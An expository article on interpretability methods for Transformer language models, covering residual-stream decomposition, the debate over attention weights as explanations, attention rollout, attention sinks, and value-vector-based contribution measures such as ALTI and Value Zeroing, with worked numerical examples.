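# Transformer-specific interpretability methods for large language models: what architectural features offer and what they cost

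## The parts of a Transformer and the two kinds of method

Interpretability research tries to find out what a trained neural network has learned and why it produces the outputs it does. Its main subject today is the large language model, a network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Engineers design the model's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers inside it, without labels to explain what they do. Most of these models are Transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says this architecture is unusually open to analysis because it consists of separate modules and because those modules add their results together.

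Model-agnostic methods ignore those properties. Some need only the model's inputs and outputs, while others work on the internals of any neural network. Transformer-specific methods calculate with parts that other networks may lack, such as attention weights. This gives researchers more numbers to work with, but it also makes the methods depend on parts that model builders keep changing.

### One token's path through the model

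*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer as a translation model with two halves. An encoder of six layers processed the source sentence, and every position in it could draw on every other. A decoder of six layers then produced the translation one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, with a mask that kept each position from drawing on later ones. Later models often kept only one half. BERT, the subject of much early interpretability work, is an encoder, so its representation of a token can include information from both sides. GPT-3 and most generative models since are decoders, where information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so findings about BERT may not apply to them.

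Suppose a decoder has to continue the text "The capital of France is". The notation follows *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024). Vectors are rows, $i$ is a token's position and $l$ is the layer number.

**Embedding.** The model looks up the token $t_i$ in a matrix $W_E$ that has one row of $d$ numbers for each token in the vocabulary:

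$$x_i^0 = W_E[t_i]$$

The width $d$ was 512 in the base model of 2017 and can reach tens of thousands in large models. Vaswani and colleagues also added a pattern of sines and cosines to each embedding to mark the token's position. The embedding gives researchers a starting point free of context. The row for "is" is the same in every text, so any information about France that later appears in that token's vector must have come from another position.

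**Residual stream.** From here on the model keeps one vector at each position, and every layer adds to it twice:

$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}_i^l, \qquad x_i^l = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^l\!\left(x_i^{\text{mid},l}\right)$$

Substituting each layer into the next shows what the final vector consists of:

$$x_i^L = x_i^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\text{Attn}_i^l + \text{FFN}^l\!\left(x_i^{\text{mid},l}\right)\right)$$

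A researcher therefore gets a sum with one term for each component. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis on this view of the architecture and points out that such a structure is rare. Even residual networks for images, the Transformer's closest relatives, apply non-linear functions to the stream or whenever a layer takes input from it.

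The residual stream's coordinates mean nothing by themselves, because one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get the same model. The stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by Elhage and colleagues' count, a hundred neurons per dimension have already added their output halfway through a 50-layer model. They suspect that the model stores more features than the stream has dimensions, which is called superposition.

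**Attention.** Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel (eight in the base model of 2017), and head $h$ adds this to the stream at position $i$:

$$\text{Attn}_i^{l,h} = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^{l,h}\; x_j^{l-1} W_V^{l,h} W_O^{l,h}$$

The calculation has three steps. The head multiplies each source token's vector by $W_V$, which gives a value vector. It takes a weighted sum of the value vectors, and then passes the result through its output matrix $W_O$. The attention weights $a_{ij}$ come from a separate comparison. The target token supplies a query, each source token supplies a key, and the dot product of the two gives a score:

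$$a_{ij}^{l,h} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{\left(x_i^{l-1}W_Q^{l,h}\right)\left(x_j^{l-1}W_K^{l,h}\right)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key vector, keeps long vectors from producing scores so large that the softmax gradients become too small for effective training. The mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero.

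Engineers usually write the last step as one large multiplication on the joined outputs of all heads. Elhage and colleagues showed that this equals a sum over heads, each with its own slice of the output matrix, so a researcher can study one head at a time. For each head and each pair of tokens, the researcher can compute a weight and the transformed value $x_j W_V W_O$ that it multiplies. In the example, the researcher would look for a head that carries something from "France" to "is". Vaswani and colleagues had mentioned, as a "side benefit", that self-attention might make models more interpretable, and they printed examples of heads that seemed to follow sentence structure.

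**Feed-forward layer.** The feed-forward layer works on each position separately:

$$\text{FFN}^l(x) = g\!\left(xW_{\text{in}}^l\right)W_{\text{out}}^l = \sum_{u} n_u^l\, w_{\text{out},u}^l$$

Here $g$ is a simple non-linear function (in 2017 it replaced negative numbers with zero), $n_u$ is the activation of neuron $u$, and $w_{\text{out},u}$ is that neuron's output vector, which is the same for every input. Researchers can therefore describe what each neuron adds by its activation and a fixed direction. Because $g$ acts on each neuron separately, single neurons are more likely to be meaningful than single coordinates of the residual stream, although many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

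**Normalisation.** The formulas so far leave out a rescaling step. LayerNorm subtracts the mean $\mu$ of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, then applies a learned scale and shift:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(z) = \frac{z-\mu(z)}{\sigma(z)}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

RMSNorm, which the Llama 2 models use, skips LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean and divides by the root mean square. The 2017 design normalised after every addition, so the residual stream changed scale at each step. Current models normalise only the copy that a layer takes in, so the stream stays a plain sum. Normalisation makes the effect of a component's output depend on everything else in the vector, since a large addition by one layer raises $\sigma$ and shrinks all the other contributions. Analysts usually fix $\sigma$ at its value in the run under study. LayerNorm then becomes a linear map plus a constant,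 which they can merge into the next matrix, but the merged matrix is valid only for that input.

**Unembedding.** At the last position $n$, the matrix $W_U$ turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for each vocabulary token:

$$f(x) = x_n^L W_U$$

A softmax over the logits gives the probabilities. If the normalisation is held fixed, multiplication by $W_U$ distributes over the sum in the residual stream, so the logit for "Paris" splits into contributions from each head, each feed-forward layer and the embedding. $W_U$ can also convert a vector from the middle of the model into scores for words.

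Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and other recent models alter one or another of these parts, but the plan is still recognisable in them.

### What each method needs

Input-output methods are the least demanding. Occlusion removes or masks one token and records the change in the probability of the answer $w$:

$$f_w(x) - f_w(x_{-i})$$

If someone deletes "France" from the example, the probability of "Paris" should collapse. LIME makes many altered copies of one input, collects the model's outputs, and fits a simple model to them, usually a linear one, whose coefficients then serve as importance scores. SHAP borrows from game theory. It treats the tokens as players and estimates each one's Shapley value, the average difference that adding token $i$ makes to a subset $S$ of the other tokens:

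$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

In this formula, $N$ is the set of all $n$ tokens. The number of subsets doubles with each added token, so practical versions sample or approximate.

All three methods feed the model texts with missing words. Most of the training data doesn't look like this, so a drop in probability may be due as much to the unusual text as to the missing word. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, add that LIME and SHAP often rely on the assumption that input features are independent, which words in a sentence are not.

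One can also ask the model for its reasons, and some evidence supports doing so. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, on yes-or-no style classification. A separate predictor guessed how each model would answer an altered question, with and without the model's explanation of its original answer. The explanations often improved the guesses, and they helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. However, an explanation can help someone predict a model's next answer without describing the computation behind it.

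Other model-agnostic methods need access to the inside of the network, though not to a Transformer. A gradient measures how much the output would change if one nudged the numbers in a token's embedding. Researchers take the length of the gradient vector $\nabla_{x_i} f_w(x)$ as the token's score, or multiply the gradient by the embedding. The trouble is saturation: where the output has levelled off, a decisive token can have a gradient near zero. Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline input $\tilde{x}$ to the real one:

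$$(x_i-\tilde{x}_i)\int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f_w\bigl(\tilde{x}+\alpha(x-\tilde{x})\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

The baseline is a choice, and for text there is no obvious neutral one. Points along the line also correspond to no actual words.

A probe is a small classifier, often linear, trained to predict a property from a network's internal vectors, such as whether a sentence is positive or which part of speech a word is. High accuracy shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that the model uses it. A powerful probe may also have learned the task by itself, so researchers compare its accuracy with its accuracy on randomised labels.

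Ablation and activation patching are harder to place. Ablation removes a component's output, by setting it to zero or to an average, and measures what changes. Activation patching copies in the output from another run. In the example that Ferrando and colleagues draw, the model completes "Rome is in" with "Italy". The experimenter copies the output of one feed-forward layer from a run on "Paris is in", and the answer becomes "France". In symbols, for a component $c$ and a replacement activation $\tilde{h}$:

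$$\operatorname{diff}\Bigl(f(x),\; f\bigl(x \mid \operatorname{do}(f^c(x)=\tilde{h})\bigr)\Bigr)$$

The same formula describes patching a unit in an image network. The operation becomes Transformer-specific when $c$ is an attention head or a value vector. The architecture then helps because a head's output is one term in a sum, so an experimenter can replace it without changing the other terms in its layer. On any network, replacing a component with zeros or noise can push the model into states that it never reaches in normal use. Later components may also compensate for the missing one, making an important component appear to have little effect.

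This division differs from the more familiar one between mechanistic and other interpretability methods. Barez and colleagues call an analysis mechanistic if it examines the model's internals and uses interventions to support causal claims. For example, plotting attention weights is Transformer-specific but involves no causal claim, while patching supports causal claims on any architecture.

### Faithfulness and the lack of an answer key

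The usual standard for comparing the two kinds of method is faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how sensible an explanation looks to people. An explanation that highlights "France" is plausible whether or not the model relied on that word.

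Researchers have no true explanation to compare against, so they use indirect tests. Two are common for methods that rank input tokens. To test comprehensiveness, researchers remove the top-ranked tokens and check whether the model loses confidence. To test sufficiency, they keep only those tokens and check whether the model gives the same answer. Both tests damage the input, with the same side effects as occlusion. Comprehensiveness is in effect occlusion of several tokens at once, so it probably favours explanations produced by occlusion.

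Faithfulness scores depend heavily on how the tester removes tokens. *ICE* (2026) scored attention-based and gradient-based rankings on seven models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1, and four English datasets, removing tokens in two ways, one of which was deletion. Deletion gave higher scores than the other removal method on short film reviews, but lower scores on long ones for most models. With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and ranking method scored worse than chance. Most of these were gradient rankings, which had put sentence-initial function words at the top. On the three models where *ICE* checked, agreement with human judgement had almost no correlation with faithfulness (below 0.04 in absolute value).

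Different tests of faithfulness may not measure the same property. Sun trained models to do better on one measure of whether their written reasoning is faithful, and the gains did not consistently carry over to other measures. Without ground truth for what a model computes on ordinary text, some researchers construct tasks in which they know what it must have computed, but a method that passes on these tasks may still fail on ordinary text. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argued against a yes-or-no verdict on faithfulness, because perhaps no explanation can meet that standard, and called for degrees of faithfulness instead. On that view, a method should be assessed by how faithful it is for particular models and tasks.

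### The case for tailored methods

The strongest claim for Transformer-specific methods comes from *Transformer-specific Interpretability*, a tutorial that Mohebbi, Jumelet and colleagues gave in March 2024 at EACL, a European conference on computational linguistics. They argued that researchers had carried probing, occlusion and feature attribution over from earlier architectures too quickly. These methods disagree with one another, are unstable across domains, and can mislead when applied to Transformers. According to the abstract, methods that use the architecture's own parts were "deemed more promising". The tutorial presented two groups of these, methods for measuring context mixing (the flow of information from other tokens into a token's representation) and methods for finding circuits (sets of connected components that together carry out a task).

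The complaint about model-agnostic methods has good support. Ferrando and colleagues collected similar findings in the same year: the results of some popular attribution methods barely change when the model itself changes, and a mathematical proof shows that SHAP and integrated gradients can be unreliable for predicting what a model would do on a changed input. There is less support for the claim that tailored methods are better. If two methods rank the same tokens differently, they cannot both be right about what the model relied on, but this does not show that a method built on attention heads would do better. Tailored methods could disagree among themselves just as much. Testing the claim requires direct comparisons of the two kinds of method on the same models and tasks.

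In their abstract, Mohebbi and colleagues mention the "current limitations" of the tailored methods as well as their advantages. One limitation concerns attention weights, which they describe in the programme as the "straightforward starting point" for measuring context mixing. Their online reading list has five papers under the heading of attention's limitations.

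## Attention weights as evidence of what the model used

A transformer computes attention weights for every prediction, so a researcher can get them without choosing a baseline or deleting words. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, called attention "naturally interpretable" because a weight has a clear meaning, namely how much one word counts when the model computes the next representation of another. People who see a heat map of these weights usually go further and assume that the heavily weighted words are the reason for the model's answer.

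### Heads that follow grammar

Clark and colleagues treated each of the 144 attention heads in BERT's base version as a small parser. For each word, they took the other word to which the head gave the most weight as the head's prediction. They scored these predictions on *Wall Street Journal* sentences annotated with grammatical relations, and compared them with a baseline that always picked the word at a fixed distance.

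One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, against 40.0% for the baseline. Another linked determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, against 51.7%. These results were striking because nobody had trained BERT on grammar. But for nouns that modify other nouns, the best head barely beat the baseline (70.4% against 70.2%). No single head did well at syntax as a whole. The best scored 34.5%, against 26.3% for always choosing the next word. A small classifier trained on word embeddings and the attention weights of all heads reached 77%.

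This is good evidence that some heads' weights match grammatical relations. But Clark and colleagues didn't change any weights to test whether BERT's predictions depended on these heads, and we can't tell from a weight what the head carries from the verb to the object.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) tested whether heavily weighted words are responsible for a prediction, though not on Transformers. They mainly used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector, called a state, for each word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of the states, and a final layer turns this average into a prediction.

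If attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance. Jain and Wallace compared the weights with gradients and with the effect of removing each word, using Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across their datasets. In a simpler model that processed each word separately before the attention layer, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84.

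They suspected that the recurrent network was the cause, because its state at one word can contain information about all the others. A large weight on that state therefore needn't mean that the word itself mattered. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) supports this. In every model tested, attention correlated better with the importance of the hidden states than with that of the input words. Transformers have the same problem after the first layer, because by then each residual stream vector may contain information from other tokens.

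*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) objected that Kendall's $\tau$ can mislead, because the order of the many unimportant words adds noise. Jain and Wallace had admitted this weakness but pointed out that the same noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and the effects of leaving words out. Those two measures agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

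They also tested whether different weights would have produced a different prediction. They kept the states fixed and searched for weights as far as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but they found weights that highlighted "was" and gave the same prediction. Such substitutes existed for many texts. Hospital notes that the model classed as showing diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words in them determine the prediction.

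Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that no model had produced these substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the trained layer that computes them and had searched for substitutes separately for each text. Their success was unsurprising because an average film review has 179 words, each with its own weight, and the search had to match only one number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

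They then ran experiments, also on LSTMs. When they forced all attention weights to be equal, the F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) on one news dataset fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They dropped the news datasets because a model that hardly needs attention is weak evidence of whether attention explains predictions. On the diabetes notes, where equal weights did reduce accuracy, they gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. It scored 0.753 with those weights, 0.699 when it learned its own, and 0.404 with equal weights.

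Finally, they trained whole models to copy the original's predictions while keeping their attention weights far from the original's. This worked on all four remaining datasets, though the weights usually differed less than those from Jain and Wallace's search. These alternative weights were mostly poor guides for the word-by-word network (0.503 on the diabetes notes). *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that this training method failed to produce different weights on question answering or inference tasks, so the result may hold only for classification.

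The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since both found that a model can make the same predictions with different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter's word-by-word network shows that learned weights contain information about which words are useful for the task, but not that the LSTM relied on the words in those proportions. Wiegreffe and Pinter also warned against expecting one true, faithful interpretation from attention weights.

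It is less clear how far any of this applies to Transformers. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the debate mostly concerned LSTM classifiers with a single attention mechanism, whereas a Transformer has many heads in successive layers.

### Replacing attention with an average

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, did experiment on Transformers: BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, all encoders, in two sizes each. For each head $h$ they averaged the attention matrices $A^h$ over a set $D$ of unlabelled texts:

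$$C^h = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{e \in D} A^h(e)$$

They then replaced the real matrix with this constant one, so the head still mixed information between positions, but in the same way for every text. Doing this in all heads lowered performance on six language tasks by 8% on average. Doing it only in the half that a preliminary training step had marked as least dependent on the input hardly lowered performance.

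The constant matrices suggest that this is because many heads do much the same thing regardless of the text. About 90% of the matrices put much of their weight on the token itself or its neighbours, and about 40% put most of it on BERT-style marker tokens at the start of the text or the end of a segment. A heat map of a head that behaves this way reveals little about the particular answer.

However, some losses were much larger than the average. RoBERTa's base version still scored 0.93 at tagging parts of speech, but its score at judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 0.47 to 0.31. Stronger models also lost more than weaker ones. Hassid and colleagues trained a new classifier on vectors from every layer of each altered model, and this classifier could learn to make up for some of the damage. The size of the loss also depends on the task. A decoder that has to find "France" wherever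 it appears in a prompt can't do so with a fixed pattern of positions, so I would not extend the 8% figure to current generative models, which Hassid and colleagues didn't test.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined prompts that forbid a language model to use a certain word. The model's attention was nearly the same whether or not it followed the instruction. The forbidden word in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 when the model went on to use the word and 0.012 when it didn't, and the words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These averages over heads and layers could hide a few heads that behaved differently, but they still show that attention to an instruction, measured in this common way, doesn't predict whether the model will follow it.

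### Attention rollout

Another problem is that a weight in layer 10 refers to a position, and the vector at that position is no longer just the word that stands there. Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) to trace the weights back to the input words. If a layer has several heads, one first averages their matrices into a single matrix $A^l$. As *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) sets out the method, one then averages $A^l$ with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the part of each token's vector that the residual stream carries forward unchanged, and multiplies the results across layers:

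$$\hat{A}^l = 0.5\,A^l + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^L \hat{A}^{L-1} \cdots \hat{A}^1$$

Each entry of $R$ is a sum over all paths from an input token to a final position, where each path contributes the product of the weights along it.

Consider a decoder with two tokens. The mask lets the first token attend only to itself. Suppose that the second gives 0.8 of its attention to the first and 0.2 to itself in every layer. Averaging with the identity turns its row into (0.4, 0.6). Two layers then give:

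$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0.4 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}^2 = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0.64 & 0.36\end{pmatrix}$$

The second token's share of its own vector is $0.6^L$ after $L$ layers. After twelve layers it is about 0.2%, and rollout assigns the remaining 99.8% to the first token.

This happens because the causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In every layer some of the credit moves to the first token, and none can move back. Less extreme weights only slow the process. If the second token splits its attention evenly between itself and the first, it keeps only about 3% of its own credit after twelve layers. Rollout therefore favours early tokens on a decoder, regardless of how the model used them. BERT has no such mask, so credit can move in both directions.

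Rollout also assumes that tokens combine linearly in proportion to their attention weights, as *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) notes. It leaves out the feed-forward layers and the size of the value vectors. It also fixes the residual stream's share at one half, whereas later work measured that share.

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from each input token to the output. Both methods matched gradients and the effect of blanking out words more closely than raw attention did. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objected that Abnar and Zuidema had compared their methods only with raw attention and hadn't used any benchmark that assigns relevance independently of the model under study.

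### Attention sinks

A weight of 0.8 on the first token is common in current models. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used models. That token usually carries little information about the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

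Clark and colleagues had already found something similar in BERT. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to the separator token that marks the end of a text segment, although an even spread would have given each separator about 1/64. They proposed that heads attend to the separator when their function doesn't apply to the current word. For instance, the head that links direct objects to verbs mostly attended to the separator when the current word wasn't a noun. Gradients also showed that, from layer 5 on, small changes in the attention to separators would barely affect BERT's output.

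The usual explanation is that softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so the head can't give zero to everything, even when no token in the text is relevant to it. It can put the surplus weight on a token that adds almost nothing to its output.

Attention heat maps are easy to misread when a head gives most of its weight to the first token. Suppose a head gives 0.97 to the first token, 0.02 to "France" and 0.01 to all the other tokens combined. The 0.97 suggests that the head is almost idle. If an analyst leaves out the first token and rescales the other weights, "France" appears to receive two thirds of the head's attention.

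Sinks usually occur with massive activations, which are enormous values in a few coordinates of the residual stream at a few tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced these activations through Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the second feed-forward layer adds the huge values to the stream. Because the stream is a sum, they remain until the second-to-last feed-forward layer adds values of similar size and opposite sign.

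Normalisation connects these values to attention. RMSNorm divides a token's vector by its root mean square. For the vector (1000, 1, −2, 3), the root mean square is about 500, so the result is (2, 0.002, −0.004, 0.006). Other small values in the last three entries would give nearly the same result, so the heads receive almost the same vector at this token for every text. Its key is almost constant too, and heads can learn queries that match it, using the token as a default target for attention.

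Three more studies from 2026 agree that the feed-forward layers and normalisation are important, but they differ on the cause. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, begin their explanation with the causal mask, which lets the first token attend only to itself. Later tokens average several value vectors, which evens out their differences. The first token therefore stands out, and a few feed-forward neurons respond to it with massive activations. To test this, they stopped the token at index 10 in Llama 2 7B from attending to any earlier token, and it became a sink. It also became one when they increased its attention output's deviation from the average, but not when they only made that output larger.

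In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise found that massive activations come before sinks, with the activations arising within a single layer (the seventh in Qwen3-4B) and the sinks appearing in the next.

For Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, the order during training is the reverse. Attention weights also determine where the training signal goes. If $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's weighted sum of value vectors for token $t$, the gradient at the value vector of token $s$ is:

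$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\, g_t$$

If every later token attends to the first one, their gradients accumulate there. Chen and colleagues measured gradients at the first token that were typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens. RMSNorm shrinks the gradient passing back through it roughly in proportion to the size of its input, so a massive activation reduces the accumulated gradient that reaches earlier layers. When Chen and colleagues trained models with a change that weakened these gradients, the attention sinks remained but the massive activations largely disappeared.

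These accounts are partly compatible, because Li and Shi and their colleagues mostly describe what happens inside a trained model, while Chen and colleagues explain why training produces such a model. But massive activations can't be necessary for sinks in general. Sun and colleagues also suppressed the activations without losing the sinks, in their case by changing the normalisation. They attribute sinks mainly to the dimensions of the attention heads and the lengths of the training texts.

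The studies also differ on whether sinks are useful. Sun and colleagues could suppress either phenomenon without making the model worse at predicting text, which suggests that neither is essential. They still think that sinks help some heads concentrate on nearby words. Shi and colleagues got slightly better benchmark results by weakening sinks, but advise against removing them completely. Some newer architectures have no sinks. On all these accounts, a large attention weight on the first token in an existing model is poor evidence that the model used that token's content.

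### What attention patterns are still good for

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recommend using attention maps to form hypotheses and then intervening on the heads to test them. That seems right to me. A weight near zero almost rules out that the head moved any information directly between the two tokens, unless the value vector is very large. A large weight identifies a possible route for information, which an experimenter can block.

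Large language models produce so many attention patterns that they are hard to inspect by hand. StarCoder2, a family of models for writing program code, produces 720 per prediction in its smallest version and 1,920 in its largest. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) used another neural network to analyze them. They treated each pattern as a 256-by-256 image, hid half of it, and trained an image model to fill in the missing parts. They first had to put the weights on a logarithmic scale, because otherwise the few tokens with very large weights dominated and the reconstructions failed.

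The image model learned to reconstruct the main patterns, and it worked almost as well on StarCoder2 models it hadn't seen in training. Katzy and colleagues then used its descriptions of the patterns to predict whether StarCoder2 would complete a piece of Java code correctly, without looking at the right answer. The predictions were correct 55% to 70% of the time, depending on the task. If right and wrong completions are equally common, the lower end is barely better than chance. Still, the results show that patterns can contain some information about success, at least when researchers keep the heads separate instead of averaging them as *Semantic Gravity Wells* did.

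Prediction alone doesn't show that the patterns cause the errors, so Katzy and colleagues also removed heads that the predictor had singled out. Removing a few raised accuracy by up to 13.6%, while removing too many made performance collapse. This is causal evidence about the heads, but it doesn't show what they do. Katzy and colleagues suggest using their method to choose which heads to study with slower, more resource-intensive analysis.

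## Value vectors and how much each token contributes

An attention weight is only half of what determines a token's contribution, because the head multiplies the weight by a value vector. Multiplying each value vector by the output matrix $W_O$ before adding them up gives the same result as multiplying the sum, so one can write the head's output as:

$$\text{Attn}_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x_j)=x_jW_VW_O$$

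The vector $f(x_j)$ is the transformed value, which the head would write to the residual stream if it gave token $j$ a weight of 1. In BERT, $f$ also includes the fixed bias added to each value vector. The sum has one term for each source token, and a token with a large weight can still have a tiny term.

### One head, three measures

Suppose a head updates the token "is" in "The capital of France is". It gives 0.7 of its attention to "The", 0.2 to "France", 0.1 to "capital" and almost none to the other tokens. For simplicity, the vectors have two dimensions, and the example leaves out the residual stream, normalisation and the feed-forward layer. The transformed values are (0.1, 0) for "The", (0, 2) for "France" and (−3, 0) for "capital". Multiplying them by their attention weights gives (0.07, 0), (0, 0.4) and (−0.3, 0), and the head's output is their sum, (−0.23, 0.4).

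**Length.** Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured each term by its length, or Euclidean norm:

$$\lVert a_{ij}\,f(x_j)\rVert_2$$

The lengths are 0.07 for "The", 0.40 for "France" and 0.30 for "capital". Length ignores direction, so the terms for "The" and "capital" both count in full even though they point in opposite directions and partly cancel.

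**Closeness to the output.** Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà proposed a measure that takes direction into account in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*. They called it ALTI, for Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions. A term $T_{ij}$ counts for more the closer it lies to the output $y_i$:

$$d_{ij}=\lVert y_i-T_{ij}\rVert_1,\qquad c_{ij}=\frac{\max\left(0,\;\lVert y_i\rVert_1-d_{ij}\right)}{\sum_k\max\left(0,\;\lVert y_i\rVert_1-d_{ik}\right)}$$

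The subscript 1 means that length is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. The output has a length of 0.63. The term for "France" is 0.23 away from the output, which leaves 0.63 − 0.23 = 0.40. The term for "capital" is 0.47 away, which leaves 0.16. The term for "The" is 0.70 away, which is more than the output's length, so it counts as zero. Dividing by the total of 0.56 gives shares of 0.71 for "France", 0.29 for "capital" and 0 for "The".

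Summing absolute values also limits the influence of the few disproportionately large coordinates, which can dominate the Euclidean norm because it squares every coordinate.

**Value Zeroing.** Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues took a different approach in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023). They set the value vector of token $j$ to zero in every head of a layer, leave all queries and keys as they were, and recompute the layer's output at token $i$. The score is the cosine distance between the new output $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$ and the original $\tilde{x}_i$:

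$$C_{ij}=1-\cos\left(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j},\,\tilde{x}_i\right)$$

In the example, zeroing "France" changes the output to (−0.23, 0), at a distance of 0.50 from the original. Zeroing "capital" gives (0.07, 0.4), at a distance of 0.23, and zeroing "The" gives (−0.3, 0.4), at a distance of less than 0.01. As before, dividing each distance by the total gives each token's share.

| Token | Attention weight | Length of term | ALTI share | Value Zeroing share |
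|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.01 |
| "France" | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| "capital" | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

All three measures put the most attended token last.

Keeping the queries and keys fixed matters because removing a token would change the attention weights. Without "The", softmax would redistribute that token's 0.7 weight among the remaining tokens, raising "France" to 0.67 and "capital" to 0.33. The head's output would become (−1, 1.33), more than three times as long as before. An ordinary deletion test would attribute this change to "The", although "The" had contributed almost nothing to the original output.

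The measures don't always agree as well as they do here. Suppose four tokens contribute (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), so the output is (0, 2). ALTI divides all the credit between the two tokens that contributed (0, 1), because (3, 0) and (−3, 0) are too far from the output. Value Zeroing assigns those two tokens zero, because removing either one shortens the output without changing its direction, so the cosine distance is zero. Removing (3, 0) or (−3, 0) turns the output sharply. The methods disagree because ALTI measures how closely each term resembles the output, while Value Zeroing measures how far the output would turn without it. They should disagree less in a real layer, because the output also includes the residual stream, so removing a (0, 1) would usually change the direction too.

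### What the lengths showed in BERT

Kobayashi and colleagues compared attention weights with the lengths of transformed value vectors in the base version of BERT, using 992 Wikipedia passages. Within a head, the standard deviation of these lengths was on average 22% of their mean. In one second-layer head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so tokens with the same attention weight could contribute very different amounts.

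For BERT's separator tokens, attention weight and the length of the transformed value vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so separators that received more attention tended to have shorter vectors. This supports the suggestion by Clark and colleagues that heads attend to the separator when their usual function doesn't apply. The correlation was −0.34 for the marker at the start of the text, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for all other tokens, so for ordinary words the weight barely predicts the length of the vector it multiplies.

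BERT also seems to limit the influence of common words mainly through the transformed values, so a heat map of attention weights would miss most of this effect. A word's frequency rank correlated at 0.75 with the length of its transformed value, meaning that more common words tended to have shorter ones, but only at 0.06 with its attention weight. When Kobayashi and colleagues left out the special tokens and punctuation, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28.

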